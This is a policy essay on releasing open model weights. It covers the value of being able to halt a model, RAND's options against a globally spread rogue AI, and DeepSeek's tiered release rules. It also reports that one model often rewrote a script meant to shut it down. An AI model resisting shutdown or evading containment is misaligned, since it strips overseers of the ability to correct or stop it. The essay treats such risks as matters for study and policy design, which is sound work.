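Halting frontier models could remove defenders' lead. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, observes that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defense and that others can revoke it. If downloadable models are safe only because defenders have stronger ones, they become more dangerous when an authority switches the stronger ones off. The authority could exempt selected defenders, but not if the halted model has itself gone wrong. Anyone who thinks danger depends on distance from the frontier therefore has a reason to want halts to be narrow and short.

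### Pathogens cannot be patched

A vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to develop and distribute than most software fixes. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology may greatly favor attackers. Even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. If the defense takes years, as Amodei fears, a six-month lead helps little.

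A specialized biological model could be dangerous without ever having been a frontier model in general ability, so its distance from the frontier would be almost useless for judging its risk. Specialized models can also need far less computing power than general ones. AlphaFold, an early program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, a language model from roughly the same period.

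The fixed reading is therefore much stronger here, but it leaves out the steps between having the knowledge and releasing a pathogen. An attacker needs materials, equipment and usually custom DNA from a synthesis company. Toner suggests stricter screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and antivirals that work against many viruses. None of these requires a better AI model than the attacker's. They could raise the capability level at which a downloaded model becomes dangerous, although most would take years to build and some attackers would get around them.

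### A rogue system has to compete

Suppose copies of an open-weight model are running without an owner and need money to rent chips. They could offer to write software, but customers can buy the same work from better models. If the copies earn less than their chips cost, they stop running without any authority having to find them. Pilz and colleagues note that a small advantage can bring very large rewards where competitors compete for a fixed prize. By the same logic, a system that trails slightly might earn almost nothing.

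That argument is less convincing for crime. A rogue agent that takes over a stranger's computer pays nothing for it, and it can ignore people with good defenses and look for those who are easy to hack or scam. Its success at theft and fraud therefore depends on its ability relative to the weakest targets. Their defenses may improve so slowly that the capability needed for these crimes is nearly fixed.

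Toner excludes the loss of control over AI from her argument. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to people with new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues also consider the possibility that models above some level of performance might be inherently uncontrollable. In that case, defenders could not rely on a stronger model either. Cautious frontier developers might decline to deploy such a model, but others could build one later as the cost fell.

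Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework's list of risks. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk more than offering the model as a service does, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. That is a reasonable description of the public record, but a weak basis for a release decision, because an incident on a private machine may leave no record. Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, also has an interest in keeping the list of risks short.

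### What is left against copies spread worldwide

If a downloaded model did become an uncontrollable threat, the remaining options would be drastic. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options that the United States could in principle use quickly, alone and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes that an AI system has spread or soon will spread across the globe and is about to cause a catastrophe, and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center.

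The first option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can create damaging voltages in electronics. At its peak, the field could put 500 volts across an antenna one centimeter long. But each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Windowless metal walls weaken the field tenfold, and the large computing centers that would be the main targets may have similar shielding.

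The pulse would also destroy equipment that people need to survive and to fight the AI system, including much of the power grid. It would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer thinks the conditions for using a pulse are extremely unlikely to all hold, and doubts that anyone could learn how well it works without setting one off.

The second option is to shut down the internet, so that copies can neither spread nor coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

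- The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop announcing the routes to their addresses. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.
- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records for about a day, and an AI system could use numerical addresses directly.
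- People could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. Hitting the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, however, as well as satellites and private links.

All three would contain the copies without deleting them. People would then have to find the infected machines without the internet, while payments, emergency services and factories that depend on it were failing.

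The third option is to use other AI systems. Vermeer imagines self-copying programs that occupy computers so that the rogue system can't use them, and others that find and delete it. Both kinds would need strong hacking skills and could themselves escape control. Restrictions that kept them under control might also make them too weak to stop the rogue system. Vermeer still considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, partly because the defenders could use whole data centers while the rogue system would have to rely on hijacked machines.

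That advantage in computing power supports the view that danger depends on distance from the frontier, but it requires keeping some data centers running. A government shutting down frontier systems would have to exempt some of them or restart them later. The study's doubts also apply most strongly to a very capable opponent. A model that trailed the frontier might be unable to reroute its traffic if the root servers were shut down, but it would also be less likely to create an emergency that justified the shutdown.

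Vermeer told Vox that people suggest such "wild options" as if they were viable. The study concludes that none of the tools is likely to be reliable, so prevention matters most, and that countries need to plan and coordinate before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise in which people playing senior American officials faced a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Many participants similarly thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker was a rogue AI system, because it had already spread so far. They also wanted quite different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. Participants wished they had prepared earlier, although an exercise can only show what informed people think, not what would happen.

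### Released models can improve

The lag is based on tests of a model around the time of its release. Users can later make the same weights more capable by fine-tuning them or by adding scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, breaks up its tasks and checks its work.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such methods and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. Most methods were equivalent to more than five times the original amount, and some to more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that eight hours on a single H100 chip, or the equivalent, substantially improved an agent's results on a set of hacking problems. That would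 cost about $16 at the price Hyperstack charged for the chips that ran Kimi K3. The gains were smaller when the agent's earlier actions changed the system it was attacking, as they do in most real break-ins.

If danger depends on a fixed capability, every such gain brings forward the date when released models become dangerous. If it depends on distance from the frontier, a gain matters only when trailing models improve more than leading ones, since defenders can use the same methods. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) gives some evidence that trailing models do improve more. Scaffolding raised the average score of GPT-5.4-mini from 0.488 to 0.750 and that of Gemini-3.5-flash, a stronger model, from 0.761 to 0.871. The gap between them fell by more than half, and the weaker model with scaffolding nearly equaled the stronger one without it.

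But the gap narrowed partly because the stronger model had fewer failures to remove. Scaffolding removed similar shares of each model's failures, about 51 percent for the weaker model and 46 percent for the stronger one. Both models are closed, and the tasks were not attacks, so the result gives reason to expect scaffolding to help trailing models but is only weak evidence that it will erase a gap on long hacking tasks.

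There may be a limit to the abilities users can add to a released model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that the first and largest stage of training sets a model's ceiling, and that later training only brings out abilities the model already has. It cites a model that learned, from just 1,000 examples, to reason as well as an early OpenAI reasoning model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) is more cautious. It allows that later training could create new abilities, and warns that a better score doesn't show whether fine-tuning created an ability or revealed one.

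If the ceiling is real, developers could look for it before release by fine-tuning the model as a skilled attacker would. Tse and colleagues recommend judging weights by the most a well-resourced user could extract from them, rather than by how the released version behaves. This test can still miss dangers, because a model that never learned a dangerous fact can use it if a user supplies a document containing it, and testers can't try a tool that nobody has invented yet.

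Toner worries about a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Nobody would then have time to prepare, because no frontier model would have shown the ability months earlier. A long halt would create a similar problem more gradually, since users of downloaded models could keep improving them while the suspended systems stayed as they were.

### Evidence that would favor one reading

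Researchers could test the two readings on hacking directly. They would pit attacking agents of different strengths against defending agents of different strengths on the same networks, then fit

log-odds of a successful attack = c + αA − βD,

where A is the attacker's ability, D here is the defender's, and c, α and β are numbers estimated from the results. If β turned out close to zero, only the attacker's level would matter, as the fixed reading claims. If β was about as large as α, only the difference would matter, as the relative reading claims. AISI's simulated networks can't answer this yet because nobody defends them.

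The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 makes it possible to test this question outside the laboratory. Mosk's method could show whether attackers have exploited more flaws since then, and in whose software. If exploitation stays flat among companies with access to stronger models but rises among those without, the stronger models are protecting the companies that have them. A rise in both groups would favor the view that danger depends on a fixed capability, especially if closed models kept their lead during the same months.

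The most useful evidence about rogue systems would be whether an agent running on a trailing model can pay for its own chips by honest work while better models are on sale. Researchers could test this by giving such an agent a small budget and a supervised account. If it ran out of money every time, METR's population of self-supporting agents would look less likely, at least without crime. If it made a profit, waiting for stronger systems to crowd it out would be a poor plan.

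The risk from pathogens should be studied before an incident happens. With the authorities' knowledge, testers can send disguised orders for dangerous DNA to synthesis companies and count how many the companies refuse. If they refuse most of the orders, a downloaded model's instructions for making a pathogen would be harder to use than they look. If they fill most of them, there would be more reason to treat the ability to give those instructions as dangerous in itself, however far the model trails the frontier.

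## Whether a lost halt should count in a decision to release weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test how much the model would help a terrorist and how often it misbehaves. Whatever the tests find, publishing ends the developer's ability to switch the model off. The developer may need to count this loss separately from the expected harm from misuse and accidents, or estimates of those harms may already include it.

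### The marginal-risk test

Most arguments about releasing weights now turn on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
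2. Estimate how much of this harm exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily new defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In early 2024 they also applied the test to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because users could fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone. The result for software flaws is out of date now that people can download models like GLM-5.3, but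 the method still applies.

The paper lists the inability to withdraw a model as one of five distinctive properties of open weights, but none of the six steps in its test addresses it directly. Whether it affects the result depends on what the analyst compares the weights with. An analyst who compares them with a web search will probably miss it, while one who compares them with the same model offered as a hosted service should list the host's power to cut off access as an existing defense that publication removes. The test also excludes a rogue agent that nobody can stop, because it covers only intentional misuse and the paper sets aside scenarios in which AI systems take over.

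The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted the idea in a July 2024 report on open weights that an executive order by President Biden had required. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, exceeded the risk from other technologies and less capable AI models, and added to the risk from weights already public. It included the last condition partly because weights are difficult to "un-release", so a restriction works best on models that are not yet out. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) called for monitoring open-weight models but not for mandatory restrictions. Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists the follow-up steps, which included measuring the lag between closed and open models and keeping the option to restrict access.

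President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, but the test remained in use. The first *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for open models. In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. They recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for a model that exceeds the closed frontier, and only light checks for one far below it. They also treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer has given up control of it. This gives the lost halt some weight, but they do not say how much.

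### Why a reversible choice can be worth more

Economists have a way to value the ability to change course, which Arrow and Fisher introduced in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions about developing natural areas. People who preserve a valley this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but they cannot easily undo the flooding. If they will know more next year about what the valley is worth, preserving it now has an additional value, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

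Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a version with two periods, which carries over to weights. Let X be the net benefit of having the weights public from next year on, which nobody knows today. A developer who waits until X is known can publish if it is positive and hold back if it is negative. The option value is

E[max(0, X)] − max(0, E[X]),

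where E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances. It is never negative, because a choice made with more knowledge cannot do worse on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that X has a 90 percent chance of being +$100 million and a 10 percent chance of being −$500 million. The average is $40 million. A developer who waits and learns the answer publishes only in the good case, for an average of $90 million, so the option to wait is worth $50 million. But waiting also gives up the benefit of having the weights public this year. If that benefit is $30 million, publishing now is worth $70 million, which is less than the $90 million from waiting. If it is $60 million, publishing now is worth $100 million, and the developer should go ahead even though it can't undo the release.

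The option is worth something only if waiting brings knowledge, as Fisher stresses, so a developer who shelves the weights for a year and runs no tests gains nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, discuss cases where people can learn the answer only by acting, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Such cases strengthen the argument for taking some of the irreversible action early. Testers can learn before release what a skilled attacker could extract from a model by fine-tuning it, but without publishing something, they will find it harder to learn how thousands of strangers will alter and combine it. A developer could publish a smaller model first to learn some of this, much as an oil company drills an exploratory well.

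An emergency halt is the same kind of option, and its value also depends on learning something in time. If nobody would have traced an attack to the model until the damage was done, the ability to halt the model had no value in that case.

### A price for the lost halt

A simple formula for the expected cost of losing the halt is

cost = p × H × (1 − q).

Here p is the chance of an emergency involving this model, H is the harm a halt would have prevented, and q is the chance that, when the emergency comes, there is already an equally capable model that cannot be switched off. If such a model exists, halting this one would achieve little, so releasing it gives up little.

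Take an invented case in which p is 0.1 percent, H is $100 billion and q is 0.8. The cost is 0.1% × $100 billion × 0.2 = $20 million. The result changes a great deal with q:

| Chance that an equal model is already beyond recall (q) | Cost of the lost halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 0.5 | $50 million |
| 0.8 | $20 million |
| 0.95 | $5 million |
| 1 | $0 |

For a model well behind the best public weights, q is close to 1 from the start. For a model that leads them, q is zero on release day and rises as others catch up. Suppose a rival will release an equal open-weight model four months later, and an emergency is equally likely at any time during the first year. The rival's weights would then be public for eight of the 12 months, so q is about 0.67 and the cost is $33 million. Only rival models that would have existed without the release should count towards q, which excludes any built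 from the released weights.

The value of q also depends on the kind of emergency. A thief who loses one model can switch to an equally capable one. But if a rogue incident comes from a fault in one model, halting that model may end the incident even when equally capable models are freely available. Suppose half of the $100 million in the top row of the table comes from misuse, with q at 0.95, and half from rogue incidents, with q at 0.3. The cost is then $2.5 million from misuse plus $35 million from rogue incidents.

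H is easy to overstate because it covers only the harm a halt would have prevented. OpenAI needed days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a halt prevents nothing if it comes after the damage. Publishing a large model also gives up less of H than publishing one that runs on a laptop. An authority could still stop most uses of Kimi K3, for example, by going to the companies that host it.

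### Counting the same harm twice

One objection to the formula is that a good estimate of harm from misuse and accidents already includes the effect of the lost halt. An invented example shows when this is right. Suppose, for simplicity, that no equally capable model is public, and that an emergency does $150 billion of damage if nobody can halt the model and $50 billion if someone can. If the model is hosted, the chance of an emergency is 0.1 percent, so the expected harm is $50 million. If the weights are public, the chance rises to 0.3 percent because users can remove the safeguards, and the expected harm is $450 million.

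Publishing therefore adds $400 million of expected harm. Of this, $100 million comes from the additional emergencies (0.2% × $50 billion) and $300 million from being unable to halt any of them (0.3% × $100 billion). The $400 million already includes the lost halt, so an analyst should not add it again. But an analyst who estimated only how many more emergencies there would be, and took the damage per emergency from the record of hosted models, would find only $100 million.

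Fisher and Hanemann likewise conclude that option value in general is not a separate benefit if the analyst has properly accounted for what people will learn later. It corrects the error introduced by a common shortcut, replacing uncertain outcomes with their averages. A release decision should therefore count the lost ability to halt the model once, as part of the estimate of harm.

Published methods are more likely to leave out the lost ability to switch a model off than to count it twice, at least for rogue incidents. Tse and colleagues count some of this loss under accidents, since nobody can fix a flaw in every copy of a released model. But their list of risks leaves out loss of control, and Kapoor's test covers only misuse.

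### When every developer expects another to release

A developer may also argue that holding back is pointless because someone else will publish an equally capable model. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. This argument sets q close to 1 in the formula.

When the other model's weights are already public, the argument is sound. When they are not, the developer is relying on a forecast, and the forecast can make itself come true. Suppose five developers each have an equally capable unpublished model, and the lost halt would cost $100 million if nobody else published. Each developer thinks that each of the other four will publish with chance r, independently of the rest. Then

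q = 1 − (1 − r)⁴.

If r is 50 percent, q is 0.94 and each developer puts the cost of publishing at about $6 million. If r is 10 percent, q is 0.34 and the cost is about $66 million. If publishing the weights is worth $30 million more than hosting the model, all five developers publish in the first case and none does in the second, even though the models are identical. The decision changes when r is about 26 percent. This assumes that developers care about harm to strangers as much as about their own gains. Developers who don't would publish in both cases.

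NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Yet its third condition compares each new model with the weights already released, so every release raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Ten releases that each made an emergency 10 percent more likely than before might look acceptable individually, but together they would make it 2.6 times as likely. Tse and colleagues want developers to review each model and, periodically, the cumulative trend.

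A rule that binds all five developers would solve the problem, since each could then expect the others to hold back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that government bodies have recognized restrictions on frontier open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for imposing them. Without a rule, a developer can announce that it will hold back as long as its competitors do, which gives them a reason to lower their own estimates of r. That will not help much if one capable developer is determined to publish regardless of what the others do. Even then, the others can preserve the halt for some months by waiting until that developer has published.

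### Benefits, and a chance nobody can measure

Even if the lost halt costs $20 million, the benefits of openness may be much larger. Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours to train, which Kapoor and colleagues priced at about $6 million at 2024 cloud rates. Everyone who downloaded the models got them without paying for that training. Researchers also benefit because nobody can withdraw the weights. Closed developers regularly retire models, which can make it impossible to repeat an experiment.

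The decision should count these benefits, which the marginal-risk test alone cannot weigh, as its authors acknowledge. They should be judged by comparing publishing this model now with the best alternative, such as hosting it or publishing a weaker one. The existence of similar public models reduces the benefits of release as well as the harm from the lost halt, and NTIA applied its third condition to both benefits and risks. A developer who claims that a release adds no risk because similar models are already public should not also claim large scientific benefits for it.

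A harder objection is that nobody knows p. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict exactly how capable models will become. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. In the first invented example, if p is between 0.01 and 1 percent, the cost is between $2 million and $200 million.

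A developer can still turn the formula around and ask how large p would have to be to change the decision. If publishing is worth B more than the best alternative, after subtracting every other expected harm, the lost halt outweighs it when

p > B ÷ (H × (1 − q)).

With B at $50 million, H at $100 billion and q at 0.8, the limit on p is one in 400. With q at zero it is one in 2,000, and with q at 0.99 it is one in 20. People who cannot agree on an exact value for p may well agree that it is below one in 20, which would settle the matter for a model with many equals. They are less likely to agree that it is below one in 2,000, the limit for a model with none. Publishing the weights without estimating p has the same effect as assuming that p is small enough.

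H can matter even more than p. If the emergency were a pandemic in which a halt would have prevented $10 trillion of harm, the $20 million in the first example would become $2 billion. Many people would also object to putting a monetary value on deaths. The formula is most useful for ordinary disasters and for identifying which disagreement a decision depends on.

NTIA points out that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. A developer that guessed p wrong can correct the mistake at that point if it hosts the model, but not if it has published the weights. Not knowing p is therefore itself a reason to value the ability to halt a model.

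### Amodei's position and the best answer to it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on open-weight models on July 27, 2026, three days after the industry's open letter defending them. He denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States does, and he considers whether anyone publishes the weights irrelevant to that fear.

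His second concern is that powerful models may help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, or may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk, partly because nobody can withdraw them. He adds that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. He would use those tests to find out whether open-weight models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger.

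Critics including David Sacks warn that scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic does sell closed models, and the same test would be harder for an open-weight model to pass, because testers would have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards, while a hosted model can pass with its filters on. But a commercial motive doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and Amodei's exemption would spare most small developers.

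The law firm Mishcon de Reya gives a stronger answer because it finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible. It still argues that restricting access may favor large AI companies and will not prevent sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities, so institutions have to adapt to powerful AI tools being widely available. It adds that restrictions would hurt professionals who use open models to analyze sensitive data or to test security with permission. In the formula's terms, q is already near 1 for the most dangerous attackers, whatever a careful developer does.

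That argument is persuasive when applied to spies and well-funded criminals, who may be able to steal a model or build their own, but less so when applied to people whose agents go wrong by accident. They will run whatever good model is free to download, so a developer's decision to hold back a faulty one could prevent an accident.

Mishcon de Reya also wants regulation to focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone, which is close to Amodei's call to test open and closed models alike. Testing a model for dangerous skills and bad behavior helps to estimate p, but it does not determine how much safer a model should be if nobody can switch it off. In the invented example where a halt cuts the damage from $150 billion to $50 billion, an open-weight model would have to be a third as likely as a hosted one to cause an emergency for the two to carry the same expected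 harm.

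## Delayed and conditional release of open weights

A developer who thinks it matters that released models cannot be switched off can still publish a model's weights, but later or on conditions. Delayed release means publishing them only after a set period, or once defenders have had time to prepare. Threshold-gated release means publishing them only if the model stays below a stated level of capability or risk, or passes a stated safety test. The developer can switch the model off until the weights are published.

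The tests have to come before the release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* illustrates this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material only after it was released. The model was eventually taken down, but copies kept circulating.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek used to release all its model weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and modify them, according to the company's description of how it trains its models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the company a failing grade in July.

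On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of a new policy for managing severe risks. By the next day the document was gone from its website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news article based on saved copies. The article gives no reason for the removal, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) still described the policy as current two days later. DeepSeek may only have been correcting the text, but the episode shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary rule.

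Under the policy, permission to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API does not extend to releasing its weights for download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek has to test the model with its service filters off, because a downloaded copy comes without them.

DeepSeek sorts each candidate into one of three levels by comparing it with two groups of existing models. One group contains the strongest open-weight models, and the other contains leading closed models. If x is the candidate's ability in some area of risk, O the ability of the best open-weight model and F that of the best closed one, the levels are:

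- L1 if x < O
- L2 if O ≤ x < F
- L3 if x ≥ F

DeepSeek makes this comparison separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model that trails in general ability can therefore still reach L3 in one area, which is enough to trigger the strictest rule.

DeepSeek can publish an L1 model after its ordinary safety assessment. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists what it must do for a model at L2:

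- compare the remaining risk with a set of red lines, or levels of danger it should not cross;
- apply safeguards, preferring those that still work after release;
- complete the tests without filters, and consider releasing the model in stages;
- get explicit approval from its ethics committee.

At L3, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a margin of safety and the company records that margin internally. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or restrict particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

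The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. That helps, but all of them work for a company that gains customers by publishing weights.

Outsiders will find it hard to check the committee's decisions. DeepSeek's model cards are supposed to summarize the test results and explain why the company published the model, but the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek acknowledges that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgment, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news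 site Actualno. Two careful committees could disagree about whether the same results show a margin.

Still, this is much more than most Chinese developers had offered. The Actualno article cites an October count by SemiAnalysis, in which only about 31 of 857 models (3.6 percent) from nine leading Chinese companies had published safety results.

### Whether the policy counts the lost halt

DeepSeek's risk management policy comes close to citing the inability to switch off a released model as a reason for caution. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek separates downloads from hosting because it has less control over how people use a model once the weights are out. According to the same article, the policy's loss-of-control category includes the danger that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

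A model that resists shutdown poses a different problem from one that cannot be recalled because other people hold copies of it. Resistance to shutdown is dangerous behavior that better training might fix, but released copies cannot be recalled even if the model behaves perfectly. DeepSeek tests for resistance to shutdown and gives the fact that released models cannot be recalled as a reason for testing without filters. But a model could pass all of those tests and still turn out to have a fault later, when nobody could recall the copies.

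程 reports that, for each hazard, DeepSeek records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. An assessor could consider under severity how much worse an incident would be if no one could switch the model off, but the list doesn't require this. Still, including the cumulative contribution is an improvement on most marginal-risk tests.

DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Its evaluators first measure an ability, then check whether the model tends to use it, and then whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. The distinction matters for rogue incidents, which require both the ability and the tendency to use it.

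However, most accounts describe the levels as comparing only abilities. If they are right, a weak but disobedient model would stay at L1. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro may be an example. It trailed the best open-weight models on dangerous capabilities, which would probably have put it at L1, yet it often rewrote a script meant to shut it down. The ordinary safety assessment might have caught that, but the policy would not have required a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

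### When the reference models improve

A model's level can fall even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a developer had finished an open-weight model that scored 158 on Epoch AI's general index in April 2026. On April 20 it would have matched the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, and been at L3. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored higher, and the open-weight model would have dropped to L2. DeepSeek compares models by area of risk rather than on a general index, but its levels would change in the same way.

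The next table uses invented scores for hacking ability and follows one model, which scores 75 throughout. For comparison, the last column applies a fixed rule that forbids publishing the weights of any model that scores 70 or more.

| Months after training | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's level | Fixed limit of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 74 | L3 | hold back |
| 2 | 66 | 80 | L2 | hold back |
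| 5 | 76 | 88 | L1 | hold back |

The fall from L3 to L2 matters less than it seems to, because DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis at both levels. The difference is in the burden of proof. At L3 the weights stay private unless the analysis shows a margin of safety, while at L2 the committee may approve a release if it finds the safeguards adequate.

The fall to L1 matters much more. It happens as soon as another developer publishes stronger weights, and DeepSeek then no longer needs the red-line analysis. If one careless company publishes a model that can help make a pathogen, every slightly weaker model becomes an L1 model in that area. This rule is defensible for deliberate misuse, since an attacker could use the careless company's model anyway. It is harder to defend for rogue incidents, because each model can have its own faults, and people who download DeepSeek's model would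 be exposed to that model's faults.

DeepSeek could solve much of this by requiring a red-line analysis at every level and using the comparison with other models only to decide how many further checks to make. This would add little work for models well below the red lines, as most L1 models probably are.

Because L3 depends on a moving comparison, an emergency halt could cause trailing developers to reach it. In normal times, a developer that trails the closed leaders by several months will seldom reach L3. If a government halted those leaders for half a year, F would stop rising and DeepSeek's next models might catch up with it. They would then reach L3, and DeepSeek would have to show a safety margin before publishing them. ChinaTechNews describes the closed reference models as those available through an API, so a suspended model might drop out of the comparison, which would lower F and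 trigger L3 sooner.

The policy would therefore be strictest when publishing weights would do most to undo a halt. This seems to be an accident of the design, and the strictness would last only until another developer published stronger weights, which would move DeepSeek's model back down to L1.

### Fixed thresholds

Many developers have instead tied their rules to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from 12 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. In principle, such a threshold does not change when competitors improve.

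OpenAI applied a capability threshold before it published its open-weight models in August 2025. Under its rules, a model had "High" biological capability if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. To simulate a well-equipped attacker, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the larger model with the company's own training methods, making it as good as possible at biology and hacking. According to the model card, even these altered versions did not reach High.

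This kind of test suits open weights well, but techniques discovered since the test could make the same weights more capable, and OpenAI cannot recall them to test them again.

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests, giving as one reason that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out. But the fine-tuning tests dealt with misuse, so they could not measure how often a copy badly altered by someone else would act harmfully without being instructed to.

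OpenAI also judged the release relative to existing models, asking whether it would advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It found that existing ones came close to its fine-tuned version on most tests. The 2025 edition of its safety rules allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. A threshold that looks fixed can therefore change because of what a competitor does, although OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly.

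Meta's 2025 framework based its limits on outcomes. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta would not release it. If the model would "uniquely enable" such an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop developing it. This second limit depends on other models, since a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if another already has the same ability. The framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that was likely to go rogue but wouldn't help with such attacks could have stayed below both limits.

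A fixed threshold better preserves the ability to halt a dangerous model, because a competitor's progress does not by itself permit the model's release. It can also be more permissive than DeepSeek's policy. In the table's example, a model that scored 35 when the best closed model scored 30 would be at L3 under DeepSeek's rule but far below the fixed limit of 70. Holding that model back would keep it possible to switch off, but nobody is likely to need to do so.

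A fixed threshold puts a developer at a disadvantage once competitors cross it. In month five of the table, a developer that keeps its weights private loses users to a stronger public model, while attackers lose almost nothing because they can use that model too. Inc. Russia notes that if DeepSeek withheld its best models, companies that want to keep data on their own machines could turn to open-weight models from Alibaba or Moonshot. Few developers will accept that loss for long. Others may move the threshold or decide that a borderline test result falls on the side that permits release.

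### How much a two-week delay can do

According to Axios, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to work on the model's safety controls. Z.ai could do that work, which concerns how the model behaves, without giving defenders a head start or keeping the power to switch the model off.

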